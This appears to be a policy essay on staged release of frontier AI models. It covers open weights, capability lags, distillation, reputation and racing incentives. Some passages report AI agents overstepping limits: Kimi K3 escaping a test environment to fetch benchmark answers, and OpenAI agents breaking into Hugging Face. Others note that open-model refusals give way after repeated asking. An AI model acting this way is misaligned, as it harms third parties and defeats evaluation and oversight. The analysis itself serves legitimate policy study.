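Anthropic described its redactions to METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding such information serves both safety and commercial purposes, because a discovery that makes training cheaper would help every competitor, including careless ones. Readers therefore can't tell which purpose Anthropic had in mind. The company could ease suspicion by promising to publish the redacted material after a fixed time, once rivals had little to gain from it.

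Secrecy also slows safety work. Cotra points out that competitors find it hard, legally and socially, to share details in private, so researchers learn how other companies train and monitor their models mainly from what those companies publish. These researchers often find system cards and risk reports too vague to copy from.

Hazardous detail is easier to deal with, because outsiders don't need a working exploit or a recipe for a virus to understand a test result. The virology figures in the Mythos Preview card show that the model improved plans, but that the plans still contained several critical failures on average, without revealing how to correct them. However, only a specialist who sees the plans can judge whether the experts counted the right failures, and checking this is a good use for outside evaluators such as SecureBio.

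Giving evaluators more access also creates security risks, because an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is a more attractive target. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to the account it uses for public models, and later somebody systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information.

Publishing the tests themselves creates a different problem, because the questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. Anthropic checked for this with Mythos Preview, and the digest reports that the model's gains on coding tests remained after strict filtering of suspect questions. The problem is worse for alignment tests because, as Cotra notes, it is hard to tell whether training has made a model behave better or merely taught it to do well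 on the benchmark.

A test stays useful for longer if some of its questions are kept private, but most people then can't rerun it. A sensible compromise is to publish the method and a few sample questions, and let an independent evaluator run the private questions on each new model. Outsiders would still have to trust the evaluator, but they could compare its results across companies and over time.

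## What changes when other developers release weights?

Anthropic could take Claude Fable 5 offline within hours in June 2026 because it had kept the weights private. This supports the premise that a developer can correct a release that goes wrong if it withholds the weights, but only for its own model. If another company has published the weights of a similar model, people who lose access to the withdrawn model can download that one instead, and nobody can withdraw it. A developer therefore gains less by withholding weights when the downloadable models are close to its own in capability.

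### What a host can correct

A developer that hosts its model can monitor its use, strengthen its safeguards and withdraw it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that a developer permanently gives up these options when it publishes the weights.

Refusal training stays in the published weights, but it is weak protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks in AISI's tests, but complied after the testers asked a few more times. CAISI (2026) found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June, allowed the model to help develop exploits.

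Some problems also appear only after the weights are out. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights of its model Kimi K3 by 27 July 2026. In August the model drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot could still change the version on its own servers, but not copies on other people's servers.

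Even a company that hosts a model can't correct everything. For example, it can close the account of someone who has obtained a working exploit, but it can't take the exploit back.

### The case for open weights

A developer that can withdraw a model also has power over the people who depend on it. When Anthropic cut off its customers in June, a company running an open-weight model on its own machines would not have been affected. AISI worries about misuse, but it counts this independence as a benefit because no provider can change or retire a downloaded model. Users can also adapt the model to their own work and keep their data private.

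Open weights also benefit researchers, who can examine a model, fine-tune it, and repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later. AISI needs open weights for some of its safety research.

Open models also put pressure on prices. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated a cost of $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for the open model GLM-5.2. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of how people use models they own. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava diseases on phones with no signal. These are good reasons not to ban open weights altogether, but neither project needs a frontier model. A free licence also doesn't guarantee access, because the data, computing power and expertise needed to use a large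 model are often concentrated elsewhere, as *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* points out.

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best recent argument for strong open models. The company first tried to analyse the attack with closed frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the logs, which numbered more than 17,000 (Fortune, 2026), were full of real attack commands. It ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead, which also kept the data private, as The Stack reports.

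Limited access could have met part of this need, since Anthropic now lifts such blocks for some vetted security teams. But a company that hasn't applied can't wait for approval during an attack, and even with approval it would have to send its logs to someone else.

### Counting only the added risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that critics should count only the marginal risk of open weights, meaning the harm they add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. If criminals would break into 1,000 companies a year anyway, and a new open model raises this to 1,030, the model is responsible for 30 break-ins. To estimate that figure, researchers have to describe the threat and the existing risk and defences, then look for evidence that the model adds to the risk. The paper found that research at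 the time was too weak to show how much risk open models added.

The principle is sound, since withholding a model can't prevent harm that would happen anyway, but choosing the baseline is difficult. Comparing each model only with the best open model already available would let small increases in risk add up across releases, so a fixed baseline, like the one in OpenAI's framework, is better here too.

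The baseline should also reflect what attackers can use. An open model that only matched Claude Mythos 5 would still add a great deal of risk, because most attackers can't access Mythos and would otherwise have to get past Fable's classifiers.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argues that some future models might be too dangerous to publish, and that developers should provide the benefits of openness in other ways, such as staged release and special access for researchers and auditors. These arrangements can support much of the research, but they leave the host in control, so they can't offer the same privacy as open weights or protect users from losing access to the model.

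The two papers differ most on how to act when evidence is limited. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence of added harm before anyone restricts open models, while Seger and colleagues would withhold weights when the possible harm is extreme. For the most dangerous abilities, withholding seems wiser, because a developer that waits can still publish later. But waiting also has drawbacks, and Hugging Face would have faced some of them in July.

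### What open models did in 2026

The evidence on open models' hacking ability changed quickly. In July, British and American government testers ran Kimi K3 on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit real flaws. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this as a sign that alarm about open models may be exaggerated.

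But that article is about a stronger model. In Z.ai's own tests in August, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 32.2% for K3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. Three days after the launch, Greg Brockman of OpenAI warned that open models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, but later evidence supports the warning.

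In October, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to exploit flaws in Firefox. Firefox's developers had published fixes for the flaws but had not yet delivered them to users. The model turned the fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. When an attacker runs the model on their own hardware, no host can block such requests.

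Open models help defenders too. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, and Axios reports that open-source maintainers can use a GLM model to scan their code for bugs. Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, replies in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The slow patching after Project Glasswing supports this argument.

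The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews don't appear to cover open models so far. If so, the reviews leave out the models that developers can't withdraw after release.

### Smaller, later or with gaps

Some developers release the weights of a smaller model and keep those of their strongest model private. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, two days before it launched GPT-5. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, gpt-oss-120b scores 141 and GPT-5 scores 150. The Chinese company Alibaba had released the weights of a model scoring 146 the month before, so OpenAI's release added little to the general ability already freely available, though it may have added particular skills.

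A developer can also offer hosted access first and publish the weights later. Z.ai did this with the full 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.3, and meanwhile published the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 Flash. The hosted period gives outsiders time to test the model while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights. The government report *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes K3's weights as still to come.

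A third approach is to leave hazardous material out of the training data. Moonshot combined this with a hosted period for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October 2026. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more reinforcement learning. It scored 65.7% in a coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training so that the model would not push the limits of what freely available models could do. It measured the effect with its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

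| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. Whether it adds much risk depends on which model it is compared with. It scores slightly lower on this test than DeepSeek's open model, but more than twice as high as the model Moonshot had published three months earlier.

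In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls Moonshot's account unusually frank for a product launch, but notes that nobody outside the company could check the numbers until Moonshot published the weights. Outsiders can still test only the released version, so they can't confirm how much the cuts achieved. Someone with enough computing power could also train the missing skills back in. Moonshot has made a stronger hacking model harder to produce, which will deter only some people.

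Moonshot AI released the weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 12 days after the model's launch, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms. On launch day, the company had promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release them by that date. It had planned an 11-day gap for K3, so the interval looks more like Moonshot's usual schedule than a period set aside for safety tests.

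Twelve days of hosted use can reveal jailbreaks and common failures, but not how easily someone could restore the hacking skills by fine-tuning, because hosted users don't have the weights. Moonshot could test this itself by fine-tuning a private copy, or give the weights to a few trusted testers before releasing them publicly.

### How far behind are open models?

The simplest way to measure the open-weight lag is to count the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the open model to when the open model's weights became public. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. The lag was 95 days for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Ergo, whose weights Amazon published on 1 December.

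A figure from the day of release understates the lag, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If developers released a new open model every four months, each 64 days behind at release, the average lag would be about 125 days.

Epoch AI instead calculates the lag for each day and averages the results. From January to late May 2026, the average lag was four months. This method counts an open model as caught up if the closed model's lead is not statistically significant. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the average would be six months.

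AISI separately tested models' hacking skills on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks on computer networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, but on the 32-step attack it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The simulated networks had no active defenders.

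| Source | Open model | What was measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January–May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release |

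AISI had found that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open models seemed to be catching up. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before the large jumps of April 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used different tests and put GLM-5.3's lag at six to seven months.

The answer also depends on the skill. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly more than the 83% Mythos Preview had scored when Anthropic announced it 129 days earlier. GLM-5.3 was still far behind Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, so an open model can catch up at finding flaws while remaining much worse at exploiting them.

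Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones, and the best closed models may not be public.

### How much time limited access gives defenders

The lag puts a ceiling on the defenders' head start. Suppose open models reach a new closed model's level six months after its developer finishes it. If limited access begins after 1.5 months, defenders have

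6 − 1.5 = 4.5 months

before anyone can download the same ability. The developer might keep the model restricted for three months or for a year, but the 4.5 months stay the same. It could start limited access sooner, and each week saved would give defenders an extra week. The 1.5 months are realistic, since Anthropic took 42 days to get from the first internal use of Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing.

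Published estimates of the lag usually count from a model's public release, so the earlier private period must be added for this calculation. Even then, 4.5 months is not long, given how slowly open-source maintainers have patched the flaws reported under Glasswing.

### Does distillation shorten the lag?

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many requests and trains its own model on the answers. This requires only hosted access, so withholding the stronger model's weights doesn't prevent it. The stronger model's developer can look for accounts that make suspiciously many requests, but it can't recover answers that a rival has already collected.

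It is hard to tell how much distillation helps. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder.

The Decoder treats K3's poor results at hacking as support for the accusation. That would make sense if closed models' safeguards had kept hacking out of the answers Moonshot collected. But K3 would also have done badly if Moonshot had not trained it much on hacking.

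Later models suggest that developers can make large gains without copying answers. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practise on security tasks in controlled environments, and K3.1 Pro improved greatly with more reinforcement learning on the same base model. But the developers may have used closed models to help prepare that training, and nobody can observe how quickly they would have progressed without distillation.

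How much distillation helps rivals catch up matters for staged release, because they get fewer answers to copy while access is limited. If they need six months to match a model they can query from the start and eight months to match one they can't, limited access could extend the developer's head start by up to two months. If distillation helps them little, keeping access limited for longer adds almost nothing to the head start.

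### Leaks and theft

A developer's weights can also become public through a leak. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked in 2022, 12 days after hosted access began. Stability AI already planned to publish them, so the leak mainly reduced its time to prepare. For a developer that never intended to publish, a leak would end its ability to correct the model.

Sharing weights privately increases the risk of a leak. Solaiman notes that a developer can't fully monitor whether approved users pass on files, lend their passwords or show a model to others on a shared screen. The host can't revoke access to a copied file the way it can cancel a shared password.

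The size of frontier models makes them a little harder to steal. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes, and copying them out of a company at 100 megabits per second would take about two and a half days. A company can limit outgoing traffic and watch for transfers of this size, though a thief with a faster connection or a compressed copy would need less time. Criminals already have reasons to attack trained models. Fortune describes ransomware aimed at models on corporate networks. These models are expensive to train and may have no backups.

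Secret theft of a model's weights is worse than an open release in one respect. When a company publishes its weights, defenders can download them too and see what attackers might do. A thief can keep the model private, and the developer may still believe it controls every copy. If the developer discovers the theft, it can warn defenders and give them access to its own version sooner.

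## What rewards a company for releasing in stages?

A developer that keeps its strongest model from the public loses sales, and because open-weight models are only months behind, it may not have long to make them up later. Most of the benefit of waiting goes to people outside the company. Supporters of staged release therefore hope the company will benefit from a better reputation, because a trusted company should find it easier to hire, sell and raise money.

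### What waiting costs

The most obvious cost is lost revenue. Anthropic could sell Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and gave them some usage free. Testing and safeguards also occupy staff who could be working on products.

A company may also lose its lead. If it is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay uses up half of that. Rivals can learn from published evaluations which abilities are within reach and sometimes find hints about how to get them.

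Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that the value of a lead depends on the market. The first company to offer a new kind of system can win customers who find it inconvenient to switch and secure scarce researchers and hardware. But a latecomer can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the rules to settle. If second place is nearly as good as first, a company loses little by waiting.

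### Who might repay the company

In most industries, companies make their products safe partly because customers avoid dangerous ones. Askell and colleagues doubt that this works as well for AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe a model is, and the people it harms may not be customers. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital, the hospital suffers even if it has never bought AI.

Lawsuits can make a company pay for some of this harm, but only up to what the company owns. So it has no more financial reason to avoid a disaster that does ten times its value in damage than one that does just enough to bankrupt it.

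Governments can reward a careful company by trusting it or by turning its practices into rules for everyone. But in June 2026, only two months after Anthropic voluntarily kept Mythos Preview from the public, US officials ordered restrictions on the company's models. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Representative Lori Trahan's complaint that the administration was deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." A company can hardly count on officials' goodwill if it can't predict what they will do.

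Recruits are more likely to reward a company for releasing in stages. Good AI researchers are scarce, many care about the effects of their work, and they can ask current employees what really happens inside the company.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei calls his version of this idea the "Race to the Top". He means that when a company adopts a responsible practice and shows that it works, competition for staff, customers and good press pushes other companies to copy it. He is not referring to a race to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

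Amodei writes that when candidates join Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Some evidence supports this. Eleven companies have adopted safety policies since Anthropic published the first one. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has advocated similar steps for the industry. But the story about recruits favors Anthropic and comes from its chief executive, who doesn't identify the practices or the rivals. Rivals may also have changed for other reasons, such as new laws in California and the EU.

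Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. This gives a company a convenient argument for building ever stronger models, since it can describe each one as a way to improve everyone else's behaviour.

Something like a race to the top happened last summer, though it was started by security failures rather than one company's good example. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Nolan (2026) observes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left.

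### When does waiting pay?

A simple condition shows what reputation has to achieve. Let C be the cost of releasing in stages, A the legal liability that the company avoids by doing so, and R the reward it gets if outsiders believe that it really is being careful. Let q be the chance that they do. Staging pays if

qR + A > C

Here are some invented numbers, in millions of dollars. Suppose R is 150, A is 20 and C is 100.

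| Chance that outsiders believe the company (q) | qR + A | Cost (C) | Does staging pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 + 20 = 95 | 100 | No |
| 0.8 | 120 + 20 = 140 | 100 | Yes |

The company takes the same precautions in both rows. With these numbers, it breaks even when q is about 0.53.

Verification matters even more if some companies only pretend to be careful. A rival might announce a staged release but skip most of the testing, which costs it 10 and avoids no liability. If outsiders believe it as readily as the honest company, with q at 0.8, the rival makes 120 − 10 = 110, while the honest company makes 140 − 100 = 40. Companies would then profit from merely looking careful. Honesty would be the better choice only if outsiders believed the pretender less than a third of the time. Evaluators with access to a company's internal records can help, because they make honest claims easier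 to believe and false ones riskier.

The reward can also shrink as staged release spreads, because a company stands out less once several others do the same. The incentive then has to come mainly from customers and recruits avoiding companies that refuse to stage their releases.

### Did investors reward the November delay?

On 30 November 2026, after Anthropic announced its training delay, its shares opened roughly 7% higher, Nolan reported that morning. They closed up 15.86%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

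The shares' rise after the delay was announced is weak evidence that investors like caution, because it came on only the seventh day of trading. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reports that the shares had already gained 10.98% on the previous trading day, before the announcement, so the price could evidently jump without news of a delay.

Anthropic may have attracted investors that Monday by looking powerful as well as careful. Over the weekend, rumours had spread that it had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The Korean market report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) mentions a Reuters story that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The report also suggests that bargain hunters were buying after the shares fell below their initial price of $83 the week before. Alphabet,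 Google's parent company, also rose 7.4% that day.

The delay was also a fairly small sacrifice, since Anthropic's other research continued. To find out whether investors reward caution, researchers would need to study many such announcements by several companies and compare the market's reaction to each with how similar shares moved that day. Some of the announcements would have to be of expensive decisions, such as withholding a finished model that customers wanted.

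Investors' views matter more now that Anthropic is a public company. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company went public on 19 November after raising $81 billion, the most raised in any initial public offering. Critics quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) expect going public to test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success.

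Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can override the company on safety and delay or stop a release. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that several people doubt this, including a former employee who did not believe the trust had "any meaningful power". The November delay did not test the trust's power, because shareholders had little reason to object while the price was going up.

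### Do companies keep their promises?

Outsiders have more reason to believe a company if companies usually keep their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined eight commitments that 16 companies had made, most of them in 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and checked them against evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Companies scored 53% on average, from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

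The companies did worst on protecting the weights of unreleased models, a commitment that staged release depends on heavily. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The score doesn't show that the weights were unprotected, because some of the companies largely did not develop models and others may have kept their security measures secret to avoid helping thieves. But a company can't earn a reputation for precautions that nobody can see. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit each company's business and include a public report on what the company did, for example six months later.

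Safety rankings are meant to make companies easier to compare. Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), using 37 indicators and evidence from before 4 June.

| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
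| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies graded twice, one improved and four got worse. If companies behaved better to avoid a bad grade in the index, the effect was too small to show up in half a year. Meta improved after publishing a more detailed safety policy, but legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching, so the index may not have influenced the change.

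Oddly, the index also gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a company can lose marks for taking a different view of the risks. A more basic limitation is that a bad grade hurts a company only if recruits, customers or investors act on it, and the index doesn't measure whether they do. Anthropic ranked first with a C+, a result that both the company and its critics can cite.

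### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic used to describe its safety policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many people took this as a promise to pause if necessary. The company dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

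GovAI explains that Anthropic's original policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version also let it do so if a competitor was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent protections. Many readers still thought the policy was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. If it slowed down while others did not, less responsible companies could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have required costly safeguards or even a pause.

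The GovAI researchers initially worried that a report admitting high risk and justifying going ahead would not draw the scrutiny, and perhaps regulation, that breaking a public promise would have. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse. They eventually decided that honesty about constraints was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They noted that the company had kept its existing safeguards and had promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's better ones if it could do so at a similar cost.

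That is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's honesty, but the episode still weakens the premise about reputation. Anthropic had worked hard to be known for safety, yet it decided that it could not keep its most demanding promise. Breaking the promise does not seem to have hurt the company much either, since it completed its record share sale within nine months.

According to the July index, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Some of the companies made their pledges conditional on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative.

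Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, was more critical. In a comment published by the Future of Life Institute, he said that companies now plan to release new systems even when this is demonstrably unsafe. This seems too harsh on Anthropic, which has since held back models though no pledge required it to. But Anthropic now decides case by case, and outsiders have less basis for holding it accountable.

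### Criticism from former allies

Safety researchers are well placed to judge whether a company is careful, and some helped Anthropic get started. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company has been losing these allies. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that it was not a safe AI lab. On the first day of trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters. One of the speakers was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety concerns. People who leave can spread the word about a company's bad practices, just as Amodei relies on new recruits to spread the word about good ones.

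The protesting researchers wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. Staged release does little to address their concern, because it doesn't limit how a developer uses its models internally. A developer can handle its releases well and still lose these researchers' trust.

Amodei replies that a safety-focused company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry, and he has called for legal limits on AI self-improvement. His critics answer that Anthropic has pushed the industry closer to self-improvement. Both could be true, since a company can improve its rivals' safeguards while speeding up their research.

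### Was the Mythos warning marketing?

When Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for public release, it also advertised the model's ability to potential customers. Critics had earlier accused OpenAI of promoting GPT-2 the same way. David Sacks, the presidential adviser, complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "spiked the cortisol level" in Washington.

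A related charge is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to suit itself. On this view, a large AI company frightens officials into passing rules that it can afford to follow but smaller rivals cannot.

These motives are plausible, but they don't settle whether the warning was true. Sacks conceded there was some truth to it. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had nothing to sell, also supported it.

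Anthropic's public stands on safety have also hurt the company. It lost its best public model for almost three weeks in June. O'Brien reports that the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk for raising ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war, and that Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. A company that wanted only publicity could have found a less harmful way to get it. Still, this harm is evidence of sincerity only if Anthropic expected it, and in April it may not have foreseen the June order.

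As for regulatory capture, Anthropic has asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Equal rules can still favour the biggest companies, because a fixed cost, such as an audit, takes a smaller share of a large budget. California reduces this problem by applying its fullest requirements only to developers with large revenues. The waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require after each new model would restrain the leading developers most, including Anthropic, so the proposal is unlikely to be aimed only at holding back smaller rivals.

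### The prisoner's dilemma

Even a sincere company has to worry about what its rivals will do. After the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories think no single company can slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure".

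In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Here are invented payoffs for one of two competing companies:

| | Its rival stages | Its rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| The company stages | 3 | 0 |
| The company rushes | 5 | 1 |

Rushing earns the company 5 instead of 3 if its rival releases in stages, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival rushes. The rival faces the same choice, so both rush and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had released in stages.

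Askell and colleagues use this kind of table to work out what could change the outcome. Let p be the chance that the rival stages. The company should stage if

3p + 0(1 − p) > 5p + 1(1 − p)

With these payoffs, staging is never the better choice. But if customers would leave a company that rushed while a more careful rival was available, and its payoff fell from 5 to 2, staging would be better whenever p was above 1/2. If the government also gave contracts to careful companies, so that a company that staged alone got 0.5 instead of 0, p would only have to be above 1/3. Reputation doesn't have to make up for everything a company loses by staging if other rewards and penalties make up for part of it.

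More generally, Askell and colleagues argue that companies are more likely to cooperate if:

- they trust one another to do the same;
- they gain more when everyone cooperates;
- they lose less if a rival fails to reciprocate;
- they gain less by breaking ranks themselves;
- they suffer more if everyone does.

Companies could correct mistaken beliefs about the risks and about one another's interests, and work together on safety research. Governments, customers and donors could offer rewards or penalties, such as public praise, fines or early access to new computing hardware. Companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on other things, though antitrust law limits what they may agree to.

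Companies can also open more of their work to scrutiny, which Askell and colleagues consider critical for reputation to help. They think openness works especially well when each side reveals a little more as the other does. Something similar happened last summer, when OpenAI and then Anthropic published accounts of unauthorised actions by their agents.

Companies also compete over many releases. One that abandons staged release today can expect its rivals to retaliate at the next release, so it has a reason to protect its reputation. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make the race more like a game that companies play only once. A company that expected its next model to put it permanently ahead would have much less reason to protect its reputation with rivals.

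By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that each attached the heavy condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. No company promised to go first. Anthropic's November measures went a little further, because it adopted them without waiting for anyone else. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, had called the summer's pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

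Askell and colleagues compare two schemes in which American companies agreed to police themselves, one for chemical manufacturers and one for nuclear power stations. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, likely in part because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose meaningful penalties. Frontier AI developers in the United States don't yet have an equivalent. METR's staff work inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, and government reviews of new models are voluntary.
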